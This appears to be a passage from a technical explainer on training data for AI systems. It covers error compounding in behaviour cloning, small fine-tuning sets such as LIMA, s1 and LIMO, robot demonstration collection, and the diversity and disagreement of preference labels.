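| First version | −2.5 and −0.5 |
| Second version | −0.125 and 1.875 |

No single value works for both versions, and the demonstrations contain no information about which one the policy is in. With the best compromise, the error grows by about 19% a step, or 31-fold in 20 steps. A policy that did nothing would be safe, since each version settles by itself, but it would fail to copy the expert in the recorded situations.

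The general theorem covers smooth policies that give one action for each situation, or that action plus random noise of a fixed kind. For some systems, such a policy's error in use is at least a constant times

1.05^T × training error

until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor is 131 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. Where the training error falls as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, cancelling a factor of 131 would take some 17,000 times as many demonstrations. The result holds for any method that learns only from the recordings, even one that also knows the true cost of each action. For some unstable systems, in which a push grows unless something corrects it, the factor is 2^T and no kind of policy avoids it.

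Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a stable system of this difficult kind. During training, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose, so a developer who checked only the held-out error would have thought training was going well. Random steering did better than every learned policy in the long run, because the system settles by itself and random pushes don't build up.

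Two popular robotics techniques did better than plain cloning. A diffusion policy produces each action by gradually refining random noise, so its randomness can vary with the situation. With action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before observing the system again. Running four or eight actions at a time improved the diffusion policy further and kept the error from growing exponentially. This is probably because the policy can't amplify an error it doesn't react to, and the system's own stability reduces the error during each chunk. Since the researchers designed this system to make plain cloning fail, the test shows that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens on real robots.

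The right demonstrations can also keep errors from compounding. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when plain behaviour cloning uses a smooth policy, its error in use grows only in proportion to T, provided that the recorded situations are spread widely enough in every direction and the expert's corrections make errors die away. A developer could get that spread by adding small random disturbances to the controls while the expert drives, so the recordings include corrections that a careful driver would otherwise seldom need to make. The expert has to cope with the disturbances but only has to drive once, and a half-trained policy never controls the car.

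## How many demonstrations language models and robots have needed

Real systems have needed far fewer demonstrations than the worst-case formula suggests. Researchers have trained a chatbot, two mathematical reasoning models and a towel-folding robot on about 1,000 demonstrations each. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal that applies across prompts, so it has less to learn from demonstrations.

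### A thousand examples for a chatbot

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves, in the even tone of a helpful assistant.

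Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other chatbots from April 2023. LIMA's answer won or tied 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Counting ties favours LIMA a little, and workers preferred GPT-4's answer on 57% of the prompts. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable. The other 6 failed to do what the prompt asked.

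To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is correct, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

Two of their other experiments support the idea. In one, the team added 30 sample dialogues to the 1,000 examples, which had contained no conversations, and retrained LIMA. Its failures in ten test chats fell from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46. In the other, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on increasingly large samples of Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the model's replies. Using up to sixteen times as much data did not improve the grades, but filtering the answers for quality and style raised the average by half a point on a six-point scale.

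The evidence is weaker for unusual requests. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples showed how to refuse a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and acknowledged that the people writing them had been in close contact with the people writing the training prompts. They described LIMA as less robust than a commercial product.

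A thousand examples can also take a lot of work to produce. Stack Exchange users had written and voted on the answers for free, and the team kept only top answers with a score of at least 10. A developer whose subject has no such forum would have to pay people to write and rate the answers. LIMA's examples average about 750 tokens. If an expert spent half an hour on each, 1,000 of them would take 500 hours.

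### Style and skill need different amounts of data

Crowd workers who compare two chatbot answers may not notice whether the model has become better at anything difficult. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, therefore used tests with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 or so examples of school mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Scores kept rising with the number of examples, D, along a curve of the form

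score ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and the task. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 10, for instance, that factor would be 1.26. The curve has to flatten eventually, because no score can pass 100%.

They also fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the first model's answers 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%. It apparently favoured chatty, well-presented answers even when they were wrong. On the questions that combine facts, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model, so preference tests are not always this misleading.

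A hundred training examples removed most formatting errors, such as leaving out the intermediate questions the model was supposed to write. Reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500 mathematics problems. So the hypothesis seems about right for style, but a developer who wants better mathematics has reason to keep buying examples.

Whether the extra accuracy is a new ability, or an old one that the model has learned to use more reliably, is harder to settle, partly because nobody had defined "ability" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition based on the length of computer programs. Let θ be a model's weights, and let δ be a target score on a task T. Then

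C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

C(T_δ) is the same quantity as C(T_δ | θ), but for a program that cannot call the model. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many hard tasks C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, but any program that reaches it gives an upper limit on that length. The programs in the study contained compressed training examples, small sets of extra weights or a prompt. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong results from an existing model. Models fresh from pretraining could reach similar scores, but typically only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training, meaning everything done to a model after pretraining, cut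 the length by several orders of magnitude.

Post-training thus makes it easy to reach a good score that pretraining has already made possible. This reconciles much of the earlier evidence, but a developer can't use it to work out how many demonstrations to buy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted only the length of the finished program, not the data and computing used to find it. A 151-kilobyte set of extra weights could have taken many thousands of examples to produce.

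### Small reasoning sets and the work behind them

In early 2025, two groups reported that around 1,000 examples could also teach a model to solve competition mathematics, a kind of skill that Raghavendra and colleagues had found improves with more data. Both groups trained their models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini model write the reasoning and answer for each. They discarded badly formatted items and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, then drew 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with longer reasoning. Fine-tuning on these 1,000 examples raised the starting model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 26.7% to 50.0%.

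In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that strong models often got wrong. They gathered solutions from official answer keys, human experts and AI models such as DeepSeek-R1, and reviewed them together to work out what made a good one. Their model, fine-tuned on the 817 problems with solutions, scored 57.1% on the same examination, compared with 50.2% for the same starting model fine-tuned on 114,000 examples from a public collection.

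| Set | Examples | Selected from | Who wrote the answers | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | Popular web posts and an existing task collection, plus the researchers' own | Mostly people | LLaMA 65B, pretrained only |
| s1 | 1,000 | 59,029 questions | A Gemini model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| LIMO | 817 | Tens of millions of problems | People and AI models | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |

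The starting model accounts for much of the difference in size between these sets and older ones. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the Qwen team pretrained it on 18 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on more than a million samples and put it through several stages of reinforcement learning. The 817 LIMO examples were added after all this training. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples, it reached only 10.0% on the AIME. They attributed Qwen2.5's higher score to the richer mathematics in its pretraining. But the Qwen team had also improved post-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

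The AIME also has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. Muennighoff and colleagues trained another model on all 59,000 examples, and it scored 53.3%, one problem better than the model trained on 1,000. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. On a larger test of 500 mathematics problems, the two models scored 92.8% and 93.0%, which is better evidence that the other 58,000 examples added little. Choosing the examples well probably mattered, since a model trained on 1,000 random ones scored 36.7% on the AIME. DeepSeek's model of the same size, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%, and Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 examples could match that.

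Not all of the example solutions had to be correct. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the 1,000. This fits the view that the model had already learned the mathematics, and that the examples mostly trained it to work through a problem at length and check its work along the way.

### When larger sets still help

Other groups continued to see gains as they added reasoning examples. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) at Meta fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on random samples of 1,000 to 500,000 questions, with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Results improved steadily with sample size on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The models learned more per example from harder questions that called for more varied reasoning. *OpenThoughts* (2025) describes a collection of 1.2 million reasoning examples. Results in mathematics, coding and science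 kept improving as the number of training examples grew well beyond 31,600, though with some dips.

More data has also made results worse in some cases. In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), a model trained on 15,000 examples averaged 59.6% over four tests, compared with 68.8% for one trained on 1,000 examples from the same source. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough and that the structure and quality of the reasoning matter more than the amount of data.

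Part of the disagreement comes from how long each group trained its models. Li and colleagues trained on their 1,000 examples ten times and their 500,000 examples eight times, so the model trained on the larger set saw 400 times as much text. Their gains therefore reflect both more data and more training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) held the number of training updates fixed and found that many passes over a small set of reasoning examples substantially outperformed fewer passes over a large one. The best dataset size varied with the model and the data, and the researchers could not explain why repetition helped. The finding is still useful to developers who pay people to write demonstrations, because reusing examples takes only computing time.

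The groups also started from different models and tested them on different tasks. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model needed little extra training for competition mathematics, while smaller models, tested on a wider range of subjects, could gain more from each new question. It seems reasonable to expect a small set of demonstrations to work when the model can nearly do the task already, and to plan for a larger set when it can't.

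None of these results measures human effort well, because AI models wrote most of the reasoning. Developers were already moving towards AI-written answers for simpler tasks. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, written after the release of Llama 3.1, reports that leading developers were buying fewer human-written answers because their best models were more reliable than people on all but the most specialised topics. They still bought preference labels and needed people to demonstrate new and difficult skills.

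Where a program can check the answers, demonstrations may need to teach even less. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model in which a minimal set of examples taught only the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The researchers expect the same result in other subjects with checkable answers but have not tested this.

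### Ways of recording a robot

Robot developers have nothing like the web's supply of written answers to train on. Text shows a language model which word a person chose next, but a video of someone folding a towel doesn't show how far each motor in a robot's arm should turn. Developers therefore have to make most of their recordings, which they do in three main ways.

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. With the two-armed ALOHA system, the operator moves a second pair of arms by hand and the robot copies their movements, while a computer saves the camera images and joint positions. The robot performs every movement as it is recorded, so the recordings contain only movements it can make. But every operator needs a robot, and most people work more slowly through a machine than with their own hands.

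With a handheld gripper, people can record demonstrations without a robot. They do the task holding a copy of the robot's gripper with a camera attached, and software works out the gripper's path from the video. People can take it into ordinary kitchens and shops, but they may reach in ways that the robot's arm can't follow.

The third method is first-person video from a camera worn on the head. It interferes least with the person's work, so many people can record for hours at a time. But the video doesn't include robot actions, so the developer has to estimate where the hands went and translate their movements to a gripper that may have only two fingers.

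The rate at which each method produces demonstrations depends on the time that an attempt takes and the time needed to set up the next one:

demonstrations per hour = 3,600 / (seconds per attempt + seconds to reset)

If an operator takes 74 seconds to fold a towel by teleoperation and 20 seconds to reset, they can record 38 attempts an hour. Someone who folds it by hand in 25 seconds, with the same reset time, could record 80. The advantage shrinks if the developer has to throw away many of the hand-folded recordings because the robot can't reproduce them.

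### Twenty hours of towel folding

The average of 74 seconds per attempt comes from *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a project at the robotics company LimX Dynamics that used an ALOHA system to teach a robot to pull one towel from a pile, lay it flat, fold it four times and put it in a box. The researchers recorded 972 attempts lasting 20 hours in all, of which 809 were expert demonstrations and 163 were DAgger-style corrections of errors. The trained policy succeeded in 99.4% of its attempts, where success meant finishing within two minutes with a single, neatly folded towel in the box.

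The recordings were not the only human input. Annotators also looked at pairs of moments from the recordings and marked whether the robot had made progress, lost ground or stayed where it was. Mao and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, used it to label the remaining recordings, and turned its output into an estimate P of how much of the task was complete at each moment. They then scored each short sequence of actions by its gain:

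gain = (P after − P before) × length of this attempt / average length

Plain behaviour cloning gives every recorded action equal weight. The team instead weighted each sequence by its gain, with an average gain receiving one half, rising to 1 at two standard deviations above average and falling to 0 at two below. The policy could therefore learn from the useful parts of a clumsy attempt, such as recovering a dropped corner, without learning to drop the corner. This let the team keep slow recordings that another group might have thrown away.

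The count of 972 covers a single skill and doesn't include the time spent on these labels, resetting the towels or training the operators. Mao and colleagues describe general-purpose robot models as needing massive datasets, which take a great deal of labour and equipment to collect.

### Demonstrations on a computer

Recording someone at a computer is much easier than recording a robot. A program saves the screen along with every click and key press, which are the exact actions the policy will have to produce. The person needs no special equipment and can work at normal speed. But a button may move when the window changes size, and recordings of real work can contain passwords or private messages that someone has to find and remove.

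An AI system can do many computer tasks without a mouse, by typing commands and reading the output as text. For such tasks, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on between 316 and 100,000 examples. On a test of repairing faults in real software, the model scored 24.3% with 10,000 examples, 26.3% with 31,600 and 39.7% with 100,000. Each step roughly tripled the data, but the first added 2 points and the second more than 13. A developer who stopped at 31,600 examples might well have concluded that more would not help.

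On Terminal-Bench, a harder set of command-line tasks for this model, the last step raised the score only from 7.9% to 10.9%, so the small model still failed most of the time even with 100,000 examples. These tasks can take dozens of commands, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Earlier training explains why LIMO's 817 examples improved results on material they didn't cover. None of the problems was in Chinese, yet fine-tuning on them raised Qwen2.5's score on a Chinese university entrance examination from 72.1% to 81.0%. The model could already read Chinese, so the examples didn't have to teach it. Robot policies can rely less on earlier training. Pretraining on text and images may help a policy recognise a towel, but not predict how cloth will pull against a particular gripper.

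Longer tasks also require more reliability at each stage. Mao and colleagues divided towel folding into eight stages. If a failure at any stage ruins the attempt, a policy that completes each stage 95% of the time finishes the whole task 66% of the time. To succeed in 99.4% of attempts, it has to complete each stage about 99.9% of the time.

If the failure rate is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, as in the simple bound for behaviour cloning, cutting it from 10% to 0.6% takes about 17 times as many demonstrations. LIMA failed on 12% of the prompts its researchers graded, twenty times the towel-folding robot's failure rate. A factory couldn't rely on a robot that failed on one towel in eight, whereas someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can ask again.

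Robots also need to be more precise than language models. Annotators could summarise the bridge article in hundreds of acceptable ways, and a slightly different word usually does no harm. But if a gripper closes a centimetre short of the towel's edge, it fails to pick up the towel, and the robot starts its next movement from the wrong place.

Finally, a policy needs fewer demonstrations if developers test it in the same conditions in which they recorded the demonstrations. Mao and colleagues varied the height of the table, but every full demonstration followed the same sequence of folds and ended at a box on the left. A robot that folds shirts in customers' homes would have to handle garments, furniture and lighting that were not in those 20 hours of recordings.

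## How the variety of the data changes what is learned

To prepare a robot for kitchens it has never seen, a developer can record many demonstrations in one kitchen or a few in each of many kitchens. Similarly, chatbot developers can buy labels on more prompts or on more answers to each prompt, and they can ask the same annotators more questions or recruit new ones. Sometimes these choices matter more than the number of labels.

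### Many places or many repeats

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports more than 15,000 trials on real robots. People used handheld grippers to demonstrate two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, the researchers made three collections, each with 32 settings and up to 120 demonstrations per setting. Only the object changed between settings in the first collection, only the place in the second, and both in the third. The researchers trained behaviour-cloning policies on different numbers of settings and different shares of the demonstrations, and tested them only in places or with objects not seen in training.

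Policies trained on more settings did better, and extra demonstrations in the same setting soon stopped helping. With 8 training objects, the average score on new objects was above 0.8 out of 1, and with 32 it was above 0.9. New places were harder for the policies than new objects. When both places and objects varied, policies trained on a quarter of the demonstrations (about 30 per setting) did roughly as well as those trained on all of them.

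The shortfall from a perfect score approximately followed a power law:

1 − score ≈ c × X^(−a)

X is the number of training settings, and c and a are constants fitted to the results. For the mouse task, the policy trained on 32 settings scored 0.93 in new places with new objects. The researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 settings. At that rate, each halving of the gap to a perfect score would take nearly four times as many settings. They fitted each curve to only six points and have not tested the prediction.

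There was no such law for the number of demonstrations. Scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 settings, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32, or 50 per setting in each case. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made a negligible difference with 16. The researchers therefore recommend recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each place.

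They tried this plan on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. In new places with new objects, the policies folded the towel 87.5% of the time and unplugged the charger 90% of the time. The towel needed only one fold, but the success rate for folding it was still well below the 99.4% that Mao and colleagues reached on a harder folding task in familiar conditions. Success also depended heavily on earlier training. On the pouring task, a policy scored 0.90 when its vision network had already learned from a large collection of images, and 0.03 when the network started from scratch.

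A standard formula from survey sampling helps to explain why repeats lose their value. Suppose that some quantity varies between places with variance B, and between attempts in the same place with variance W. If a researcher records K attempts in each of M places, the variance of the overall average is

B/M + W/(MK)

Extra attempts in the same places shrink only the second term, while extra places shrink both. A policy is not an average, so the formula is only an analogy, but it also shows how the cost of moving affects the choice. If setting up in a new place takes time s and one attempt takes time d, the most precise average for a given amount of time comes from

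K = √[ (s/d) × (W/B) ]

If setup takes ten minutes, each attempt takes 20 seconds and the variances are equal, K is between 5 and 6. More demonstrations stop helping at about the recommended 50, so a developer who can move quickly between places might do better by collecting fewer demonstrations in each and visiting more places.

### More prompts or more answers

For language models, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, found an advantage in ranking more answers to the same prompt. They started from Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, which have two answers per prompt, and added answers from two other models. They then fixed the total number of ranked answers at 48,000 and compared three ways of dividing them among prompts. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave the trained policies' outputs.

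| Policy and training method | 24,000 prompts, 2 answers each | 16,000 prompts, 3 answers each | 12,000 prompts, 4 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, full ranking | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, best answer only | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| 7 billion parameters, full ranking | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| 7 billion parameters, best answer only | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

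For all four combinations of policy and method, increasing the answers per prompt from two to four on 3,000 prompts raised the score more than increasing the prompts from 3,000 to 24,000 with two answers each. GPT-4 ranked the three versions of the larger policy in the same order as their scores.

For Llama 2, Meta had annotators write a prompt and choose between two answers, mainly because this simple format let the company cover as many different prompts as possible. Meta drew the two answers from different versions of the model to make them more varied, and left other formats to future work.

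Song's result depends on how labels are counted, so it isn't direct evidence against Meta's choice. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, so 12,000 rankings contain 72,000 pairs, against 24,000 in the two-answer version. If every order is equally likely, a ranking of four carries log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits and a single pair carries one, so the 12,000 rankings carry about 2.3 times as much information. Annotators would read 48,000 answers either way but make more decisions when ranking four. Using the same number of answers is therefore fair if reading takes most of their time, but favours long rankings if deciding does.

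A reward model, rather than people, ranked all the answers in this experiment, and it could do so consistently even when they were close in quality. People ranking four similar answers would make more mistakes. Longer rankings also provide a better top answer to train on. If quality is normally distributed, the best of two random answers is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is 1.03 above. This helps to explain why results also improved when training used only the best answer.

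Hou and colleagues found the reverse for mathematics questions, but they sampled 5 to 40 solutions per question, while Song and colleagues increased the number of answers per prompt from two to four. Both results could be right, because a third answer to a prompt probably teaches a model more than a thirtieth does.

The robot results conflict with Song's less than they first appear to. A fiftieth demonstration in the same kitchen mostly repeats the first 49, whereas a new answer to the same prompt can be compared with every earlier one. The robot researchers also started from a single setting and tested the policies somewhere new, while even the smallest version in Song's table had 12,000 prompts, and the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. Song's policies had already been trained on a great deal of text. A developer whose prompts cover only a few subjects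 has no reason to expect that more answers per prompt will make up for the missing subjects.

Counting prompts is also a crude way to measure their variety, since two prompts may ask almost the same thing. Song's team proposed

diversity = u × √m

where m is the number of prompts and u is the share of two-word sequences that remains after removing repeats. They chose the square root by hand for this dataset, to reflect diminishing returns. Across 24 training sets, policy scores followed a straight line in this measure much more closely than a straight line in the number of prompts. Some of that improvement must come from the square root, because scores rise more and more slowly as prompts are added.

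Using the diversity measure to choose prompts brought little benefit. The team added 6,000 prompts to an existing 6,000, picking ones that shared few word sequences with a small sample of the existing prompts. This raised the measure from 18.86 to 19.75. The resulting set scored better than 12,000 random prompts in five of six tests, with an average gain of about a quarter of a point over all six. Two-word sequences capture little of a prompt's meaning. "Why did the council shut the bridge?" and "What made them close the crossing?" share none, so they would count as entirely different prompts.

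### When a small dataset beats a large one

Shen and colleagues compared four public preference datasets by training reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large samples of each. The datasets were Anthropic's dialogues, the general-purpose UltraFeedback, votes from the chatbot site Arena, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. Doubling the data raised accuracy most on PKU-SafeRLHF, by 2.4 to 4.7% on average. It raised accuracy less on the other three, and on every dataset it helped the larger reward models less than the smaller ones.

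One reason may be that some datasets contain more repetition than others. Reward models needed at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF to get within 5% of their final accuracy, but only 10 to 25% of Anthropic's data, depending on the model.

Those accuracies are for test comparisons from the same dataset. The team also used RewardBench, a public set of tests for reward models, where more data often didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every sample size, Anthropic's data for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. In one case, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from Anthropic. So a developer should check what a dataset covers before paying to enlarge it.

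Accuracy can also hide the harm that wrong labels do. These reward models tolerated a large share of flipped labels without losing much accuracy, but their predictions moved towards 50%. The arithmetic is simple. If annotators prefer A with probability p, and a fraction f of labels is flipped at random, the recorded label favours A with probability

f + p(1 − 2f)

With p = 0.95 and f = 0.3, this is 0.68. A is still preferred more often than not, so accuracy need not change. But the reward gap that fits the labels falls from 2.9 to 0.75, so a policy trained with the same KL penalty is pushed much less strongly towards A.

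With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79 and 95% of their original accuracy. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so a model that started at 70% would still be well above chance if it kept 95% of its accuracy (67%), but only slightly above it if it kept 79% (55%). The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data, whose labels Shen and colleagues suspect were noisier from the start.

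### Asking more kinds of people

Most preference datasets include little information about who gave the labels. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and surveyed them about their background, values and hopes for AI. Participants then chose their own topics for conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers on a sliding scale. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, with each person's ratings linked to their detailed survey profile.

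In the survey, people scored the importance of qualities such as accuracy and fluency at 86 to 89 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, with fairly little spread. Their scores for whether a model should reflect their values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Recruiting a wider group therefore probably makes little difference to labels for factual questions but a large difference to labels for advice about religion or family.

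Kirk and colleagues asked everyone to hold some conversations about their values, some about controversial subjects and some about anything they liked, and these instructions significantly changed the topics they chose. People's backgrounds had some effect too, but people from many backgrounds chose each topic. A developer who wants prompts about difficult subjects may therefore get more of them by asking than by recruiting a wider range of people.

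PRISM still leaves many people out. All its participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The researchers could get samples matched to census data only in the United Kingdom and the United States. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later project on fitting models to individual users, nevertheless relied on PRISM because few other datasets have the information needed.

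### Answers that offer no real choice

A wider group of annotators helps only if the answers they compare differ in ways they care about. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are grieving. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the annotators' choices can't show that some of them would have preferred a religious one.

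For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, each with three answers chosen to reflect different values and one ordinary answer from a Llama model. Preferences varied widely within every country, both between traditional and secular values and between security and self-expression.

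The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, almost all the models' answers were secular and self-expressive on average, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included one with traditional values. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably help.

The remedy was to ask one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. Independent sampling would be an expensive way to get there. If each answer has the same chance q of being traditional, a set of n includes at least one with probability

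1 − (1 − q)^n

A share of 15% with four answers means that q is about 4%, so reaching 60% would take 23 answers per prompt.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tested whether training could pick up these preferences. Four common methods struggled with PRISM's original answers, even though 21 models had written them. All four did much better with sets of answers that a single model had written to be diverse. The team generated answers the same way to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries.

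Not every kind of difference between answers helps much. Two answers can share hardly any words and still express the same values. Shen and colleagues used a text-similarity score to pick out pairs of dissimilar answers. Training on these pairs often helped their smallest reward model, but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

### Is disagreement error or information?

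Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, questioned the usual practice of treating a dissenting vote as a mistake when training a reward model. They studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. On 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, annotators disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

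The researchers read samples of these pairs to see why annotators disagreed. Answer length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. For example, one person might prefer a 53-word answer on whether to give a gold or silver necklace, and another might prefer 356 words. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed, were a factor in 14% and 24%. The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects people's tastes. But they inferred the reasons from the text, and a difference in length doesn't prove that length decided anyone's vote.

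An ordinary reward model can't represent this kind of disagreement. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A and B equal rewards, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart. In practice, reward models often did worse, predicting a clear winner on pairs that divided people.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer, so the difference between two answers' rewards has a distribution. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, and a difference of more than 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. If the mean difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.25, about 95% of people should call a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13% should call a tie, while 31% should strongly prefer one answer and 31% the other.

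On the first dataset, the new model and an ordinary one both predicted individual votes with 66% accuracy. The new model was better at recognising pairs that strongly divided people. Given one such pair and one other pair, it would rank the divisive one higher 62% of the time, while the ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing. So a model can learn something about which pairs divide people, though 62% is far from reliable.

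Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the further possibility that some annotators have no settled view. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. Because the team chose these cases for their inconsistency, the proportion doesn't show how common such answers are.

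In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. In 17% of cases where two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another such request.

These inconsistencies skewed the combined ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Background and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't have screened these people out in advance.

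The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may favour severe raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

Asking the same person the same question again can separate some of these explanations. Suppose 100 annotators split evenly between a plain summary of the bridge article and a lively one. All of them will repeat their answers next month if they have firm tastes, but only about half will if they are guessing. Collecting more single votes won't distinguish these cases, because both produce an even split, but repeating a small share of the questions will. Even this can miss a misunderstanding, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean comforting will both look consistent.

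The right response to disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If they are making random mistakes, more votes per pair will help. If they are guessing because the question gives them nothing to judge, the developer should drop the question. If they have firm differences in taste, those are worth recording, and the developer then has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

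### How many labels more groups require

Learning what each group wants can take many more labels than learning the average. Measuring the share of a group that prefers one answer, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, takes about 384 people if opinion is evenly split. Doing this for ten groups takes about 3,840 people. If the smallest group makes up 2% of the population, a developer recruiting at random would need about 19,200 people to find 384 of its members, so it is usually cheaper to recruit from that group directly.

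Kirk and colleagues needed at least 300 people for each of the two census-matched samples in PRISM. A sample of that size gives national opinion on one question to within about 6 percentage points. A minority that makes up a tenth of the sample has 30 members, so the margin of error for that group is 18 points. Sampling 300 people from each of the 75 countries in PRISM would take 22,500 people, fifteen times as many as took part.

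More ratings from the same people are a poor substitute for ratings from more people. The formula for places and attempts also applies to people and ratings. PRISM has about 46 ratings per person. If lasting differences between people account for a tenth of the variation in ratings, an average over all 68,371 ratings is only as precise as one over 12,500 ratings, each from a different person.

Collecting several votes on the same pair also uses up labels that could have covered new prompts. Community Alignment has more than 2,500 sets of answers that at least ten people judged. With ten votes, the standard error on an even split is 16 percentage points, so ten votes can distinguish near-agreement from an even split, but not a narrow majority from a narrow minority.

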